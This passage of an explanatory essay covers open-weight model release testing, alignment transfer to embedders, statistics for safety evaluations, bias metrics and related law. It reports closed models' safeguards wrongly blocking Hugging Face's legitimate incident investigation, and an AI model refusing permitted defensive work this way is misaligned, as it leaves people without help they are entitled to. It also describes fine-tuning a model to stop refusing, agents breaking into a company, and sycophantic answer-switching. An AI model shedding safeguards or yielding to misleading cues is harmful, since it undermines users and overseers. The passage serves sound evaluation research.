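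Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on rare facts. Biased hiring decisions don't depend on rare facts either, and no one could remove every text from which a model might learn to treat job applicants differently.

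Results from a larger model are less encouraging, but the measure tested was milder. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, though a model can still learn a fact it sees half as often. The finished model did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't had its data halved.

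### Testing the strongest modified version

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to turn gpt-oss into the most dangerous model it could before deciding whether to release it in August 2025, rather than relying on the model's refusals. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

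The researchers trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser. Modification was necessary because refusals could hide what the model was able to do. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after modification it scored above the human experts' 20%.

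The release decision can then use two comparisons. Let $c(\theta')$ be the dangerous ability of the strongest modified version that the developer managed to make, and $T$ the level at which release would be unacceptable. The absolute test is

$$c(\theta') + m < T$$

where $m$ is a margin for attackers who do better than the developer did. The marginal test asks how far $c(\theta')$ exceeds what people can already get from other open models. How often the original refuses appears in neither. If every refusal vanishes the day after release, the decision still stands. The refusals keep some value for people who use the model unmodified.

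The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3 on three of four internal biology tests and one point better on the fourth. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its term for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. Training the model for hacking barely improved its results, and no model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the modified model had not reached High capability in either field.

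On the marginal test, the modified gpt-oss was generally the best open model in biology, though usually only slightly. Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

This approach also has the problem of budgets, since Wallace and colleagues had to stop at some point. They list reasons they may have underestimated the model's full ability, including small training sets and simple tools. Tools will improve while the released weights stay available. But their claim can still hold despite a moderate underestimate if $m$ is large enough, whereas a claim that refusals are permanent fails as soon as one attack succeeds. It would also help if outsiders repeated the exercise, since OpenAI was assessing its own release.

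Under the marginal test, small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each new open model may exceed the previous best by three points on a test of dangerous ability, the best open model could score 30 points higher after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### What developers have done since

Some later releases have followed a similar pattern. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small through its own evaluations, early access for four outside organisations and a worst-case fine-tuning study. The company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input might make a harmful ability easier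 to use.

DeepSeek has changed its approach within a year. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the model's documentation mentioned no safety testing before release. A policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026 sets three levels, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*:

| Ability of the new model | Condition for publishing the weights |
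|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the global frontier | Risk analysis, mitigation, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; staged release considered |
| At or above the global frontier | Not allowed unless a documented analysis shows an adequate safety margin |

Permission to offer a model online no longer implies permission to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to test candidates for download with the online service's protections switched off. This is more realistic than testing the chatbot, but weaker than OpenAI's procedure if the model's own refusals remain in place. The policy doesn't require any particular model's weights to be withheld.

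Other companies have tried to reduce the dangerous ability itself. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with weaker offensive hacking skills, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The article also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, about 31, had published safety test results.

### The case for open release

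Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports this incident and a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

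Thinking Machines Lab adds that open weights let people inspect and correct a developer's choices, and keep expertise from concentrating in a few companies. In safety research, for example, Karvonen and Marks could reduce racial gaps in hiring decisions by editing hidden states only because they had the weights. The experiments in *TamperBench* and *A Few Steps Further* that exposed weak defences also required the weights.

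The main counterargument is that a developer can't withdraw published weights or see how people use them. CBS News points out that because Claude runs on a service Anthropic oversees, the company could detect and ban accounts that had used it in ways that might support biological weapons development. No one can detect and ban users of a downloaded model this way.

The strength of these arguments depends on the model. If the strongest modified version adds little to what people can already download, refusing to publish it would prevent little harm and would lose the benefits. For a model that could give a novice serious help with a weapon, the permanence of release matters much more. Thinking Machines Lab proposes intermediate steps, such as monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders. These would preserve some of the benefits, but Hugging Face's experience shows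 that defenders who depend on a provider's permission may not get it in the middle of an attack.

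## Experiments that would show whether alignment carries over

BehnamGhader and colleagues tested harmful searches, and Chan and colleagues tested matched pairs of embedders, but neither study did both. The missing experiment would run harmful searches on matched pairs.

### A matched pair of embedders

Researchers could convert a base model and its aligned version into embedders with the same attention, pooling, labelled pairs and number of training steps, repeating the procedure with several random seeds. Both models would need to receive the same tokens. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, ran five base models with their aligned versions' tokenizers, so only the weights differed within each pair.

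Testing two more versions of the model would help explain any difference. The first gets the same assistant training as the aligned model but no safety examples. If it behaves like the aligned model, general assistant training caused the difference, not safety training. The second is the checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, if the developer has published it. Comparing it with the aligned model separates the effect of RLHF from the effect of the supervised demonstrations.

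Each harmful query needs a similar harmless one, such as "how to renew a passport" for "how to forge a passport", and the passages for both should have the same format and writer. The collection should also contain safe passages on the harmful topics, so that an embedder can rank a safe passage first for a harmful query.

Let $H$ be the share of harmful queries for which an embedder puts a matching passage in its top five, and $S$ the same share for the harmless twins. The effect of alignment is

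$$D = (H_{\text{aligned}} - H_{\text{base}}) - (S_{\text{aligned}} - S_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose the base embedder finds 80% of the harmful passages and 82% of the harmless ones, and the aligned embedder finds 72% and 80%. Then $D$ is −8 − (−2) = −6 points. The other two points of the eight-point drop for harmful passages come from worse retrieval overall.

This subtraction is reliable only when the two embedders search about equally well. One of Chan and colleagues' pairs did not meet this condition. The experimenter should therefore save both embedders at intervals during contrastive training and compare versions with equal harmless scores.

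The experimenter also has to decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter. With a margin of three points, the possible results are:

| 90% confidence interval for $D$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below −3 | Transfer: the aligned embedder finds fewer harmful passages |
| Entirely between −3 and +3 | No transfer large enough to matter |
| Entirely above +3 | Reversal: the aligned embedder finds more harmful passages |
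| Anything else | Undecided at this margin |

An interval from −5 to −1 would show some transfer, but not whether the transfer is large enough to matter. The effect could also be reversed, as the earlier example of the bomb query suggested.

The experiment also needs a case where the answer is already known, such as the drop in harmful retrieval that BehnamGhader and colleagues achieved with LLM2VEC-GEN. If the new test can't detect that drop, its failure to find one elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists.

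### How many queries are enough

The simplest calculation applies to tests where failures are rare, such as refusals. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures on 520 queries, the number in AdvBench-IR, is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.58%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass this test 59% of the time. The same formula gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 queries without a failure to bound the rate at 0.1%. If one query fails, about 4,700 are needed.

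The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. Many harmful prompts are variations on the same few requests. For one experiment, BehnamGhader and colleagues selected 50 diverse queries from the 520. If the full set carried only as much information as 50 independent queries, the bound would rise from 0.58% to about 6%.

Harmful retrieval isn't rare, so the embedding experiment has to compare two large percentages. Suppose the two embedders disagree on 15% of the harmful queries and 15% of the harmless ones, with the disagreements split about equally in each direction. If the two sets of disagreements are independent, the standard error of $D$ is roughly

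$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 + 0.15}{n}}$$

With 520 pairs of queries, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. If the experiment finds $D = -4$, the 95% interval runs from −8.7 to +0.7. Because the interval includes zero, a researcher could report "no significant difference". That would not show that there is no effect, because the interval also includes a drop as large as the one LLM2VEC-GEN produced in the 4B model.

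An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two embedders differ by at least a margin set in advance. The researcher claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies inside that margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each edge. With 520 pairs, the interval extends four points either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside a margin of ±3 points whatever the result. With 4,000 pairs, it extends 1.4 points, and two truly equal embedders would pass 93% of the time.

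Testing more queries doesn't remove differences between training runs. These differences were small in Chan and colleagues' study, where the standard deviation of each gap over three seeds was at most 0.14 points. But harmful retrieval may vary more, and results from one pair of models don't establish what alignment does in other model families.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) illustrates the difference between finding no significant effect and showing that two groups are scored nearly equally. Eight language models scored fictional applicants whose surnames were either common or associated with Chile's elite. The two groups' scores counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.10 standard deviations, a margin set in advance. Five models met it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to +0.5 points.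 For GPT-5.4 Nano, it ran from −6.9 to +4.4, exceeding the margin of about 3.7 points in both directions. Neither model showed a statistically significant difference, but only Claude's result is evidence of near-equality.

Many evaluations run neither test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

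### The same design for ranking

In a ranking test, the base model and the aligned model each rank pairs of answers to the same dangerous request, one safe and one harmful. The answers in each pair are equally long so that length doesn't affect the ranking. As a control, both models also rank harmless pairs in which one answer is more accurate than the other. Alignment carries over if the aligned model puts the safe answer first more often than the base model does, while the two rank the harmless pairs equally well.

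Each model should rank every pair separately by likelihood, by the probability of "yes", and by a written verdict. If the aligned model's written verdicts are right but its likelihoods rank the harmful answer first, the problem is the change of readout. If both are wrong, the model may not recognise the harm in this kind of text.

For hiring, Wang and colleagues have compared base and aligned models on matched CVs, but only by having the models choose "1" or "2". Repeating the comparison with likelihoods and embeddings would show whether the changes they found also appear in those scores. Qualifications can again serve as the control.

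The test should use the employer's actual selection rate, which can require a lot of data. Suppose an employer picks the top 1% and an auditor has 10,000 applications from each of two groups. If the employer selects 100 people from each, the 95% interval for the ratio of the selection rates runs from 0.76 to 1.32, which doesn't rule out the 30% advantage that a shift of 0.1 standard deviations produced in the earlier example. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations may therefore be too wide for a strict screen, even if it suits a lenient one.

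### Modified weights need a curve

The plots of harmfulness and general ability suggested earlier for deliberate attacks would suit ordinary fine-tuning too. Here the experimenter should fine-tune both the aligned model and its base version on the same data and test them at intervals. These are invented figures for the share of unsafe answers:

| Training steps | Starting from the aligned model | Starting from the base model |
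|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 60% |
| 100 | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 54% |

In this example, the original alignment still makes a difference after 1,000 steps but not after 10,000. The base model matters because it shows how the new data would affect a model without alignment training.

The experiment needs several models and datasets, since both affected the outcome in Springer and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, and it needs many seeds. If five training runs all stay safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would fail is 45%, using the exact formula, which is better than $3/n$ for so few runs. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, which is practical for small adapters but expensive for large models. Researchers who can afford only five runs should publish all five curves, because an average can hide one run that lost its refusals early.

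### What hidden states can add

Measuring hidden states often takes less effort than testing an application. Researchers call a bias score intrinsic if it comes from a model's vectors and extrinsic if it comes from a system's performance on a task. They hope that intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, predicts bias in the systems that use them. They made many versions of the embeddings with more or less bias, measured, for example, by how close words for men and women lay to words for careers or family. They then used these embeddings in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech. The bias scores for the embeddings and the systems had a moderate positive correlation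 for pronouns with one type of embedding, but no correlation or a negative one in most conditions.

Later work narrows this finding. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with intrinsic scores built from the same words as the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even an embedding with an intrinsic score of zero left a gap of around 0.1 in the pronoun system's accuracy score (F1). *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the intrinsic score came from a different dataset. Agreement between intrinsic scores and application tests seems to depend on measuring the same bias in similar text.

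Results for language models are also mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites studies that found weak correlations after fine-tuning and others that found stronger ones with prompting and summarisation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metric for the pretrained model and for later tasks, and found that the model's biases can transfer to those tasks.

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for hidden-state measures. The researchers describe each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, so that a model can be compared with its fine-tuned version. They then measure whether sentences about a social group have moved towards positive or negative descriptions. This shift correlated with changes in biased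 output in 15 of 18 settings, with correlations as strong as 0.84. The correlation was weaker with adapters, and for one Gemma model with adapters it was near zero (−0.04) on one benchmark.

The study's design probably made a correlation easier to find. Jeliński and colleagues trained one version of each model on harmful data and one on harmless data, then averaged their weights in five proportions. Hidden states and outputs change together along this series. The series also has only seven related models per setting, although the researchers count each social group in each model as a separate observation. The method takes about three minutes per model, so it could be a good way to choose which fine-tunes to test properly. It can't replace that testing, because cosines between hidden states can change without any change in the outputs.

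Abdullah X made a different comparison, between the associations models stated when forced to and the decisions they made, and found no such link. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but its decisions hardly differed. The correlation across the eight models was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the result doesn't rule out a strong relationship. The study measured only outputs, not hidden states.

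### Why intervening is stronger evidence

Hidden states and behaviour can be correlated because the same training changed both. An intervention changes the hidden states directly while the prompt and weights stay the same, so a change in behaviour must come from the intervention.

Gupta and colleagues studied models that abandon a correct answer after a misleading hint, such as a user's wrong guess. They found a direction in the hidden states that separated the cases where a model gave in from those where it resisted. Given one case of each kind, the direction could be used to tell which was which 69% to 82% of the time on average, depending on the model. Subtracting it from the hidden states corrected 7% to 20% of the wrong answers, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of the right ones. Subtracting a random direction at the same strength corrected under 5%. This test showed that the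 direction affects the behaviour and that removing it leaves most of the errors, neither of which could be learned from classification accuracy alone.

Four of the five base models gave in less than 5% as often as their aligned versions. Training that makes a model more helpful can make it worse in another respect, which is another reason to include reversal among the possible results.

Interventions can also reveal an effect when correlations are modest. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models and found that the correlation between bias in their written reasoning and bias in their answers was mostly below 0.6. Yet inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt reduced biased answers in all five.

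The equivalent step in the embedding experiment would be to remove a refusal direction from the aligned embedder's vectors and rerun the searches. If harmful retrieval rises to the base embedder's level while harmless retrieval stays the same, and removing a random direction has no such effect, the refusal direction explains the transfer.

### Who can run the tests, and who must

Anyone with a few high-end graphics cards can run the embedding experiment on open models. Training an 8-billion-parameter LLM2VEC-GEN embedder took about 3.5 hours on two H100s, so training four versions with five seeds each would take about 70 hours if each run took as long. Only the developer of a closed embedding model can run the experiment on it, because no one else has both the starting weights and the training recipe, but customers can still test the model's search results. Testing written decisions is cheap.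 Abdullah X's 8,256 accepted responses cost about three dollars, though the planned robustness checks were not run because total spending had passed a preset limit of under seven dollars.

The law requires much less than these experiments. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties that a company modifying the model usually doesn't. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls this threshold an indicative rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

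Very little fine-tuning comes near that threshold. Even the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 0.05% of the original training compute, some 600 times below the threshold. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for most general-purpose models is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. To reach that, a modifier would have to train a model the size of Qwen3-8B on roughly 680 billion tokens. Compute is also a poor measure of how much safety a model loses, as Guo and colleagues' runs with 100 Alpaca examples showed.

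A modifier who crosses the threshold may still not have to repeat the safety tests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the usual duties are documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, all limited to the modification. The full risk obligations apply only to those who modify models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the original developer's later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer can't use the threshold to avoid its own duties.

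New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. Because the law regulates the tool instead of the model, the audit covers whatever readout the tool uses, including an embedding or a probability. But the audit doesn't have to cover disability, the one characteristic that aligned models penalised on average in Wang and colleagues' study. The law also doesn't require matched CVs or a comparison with a base model, so an audit can find a gap between groups without showing whether alignment caused it, reduced it or had no effect.
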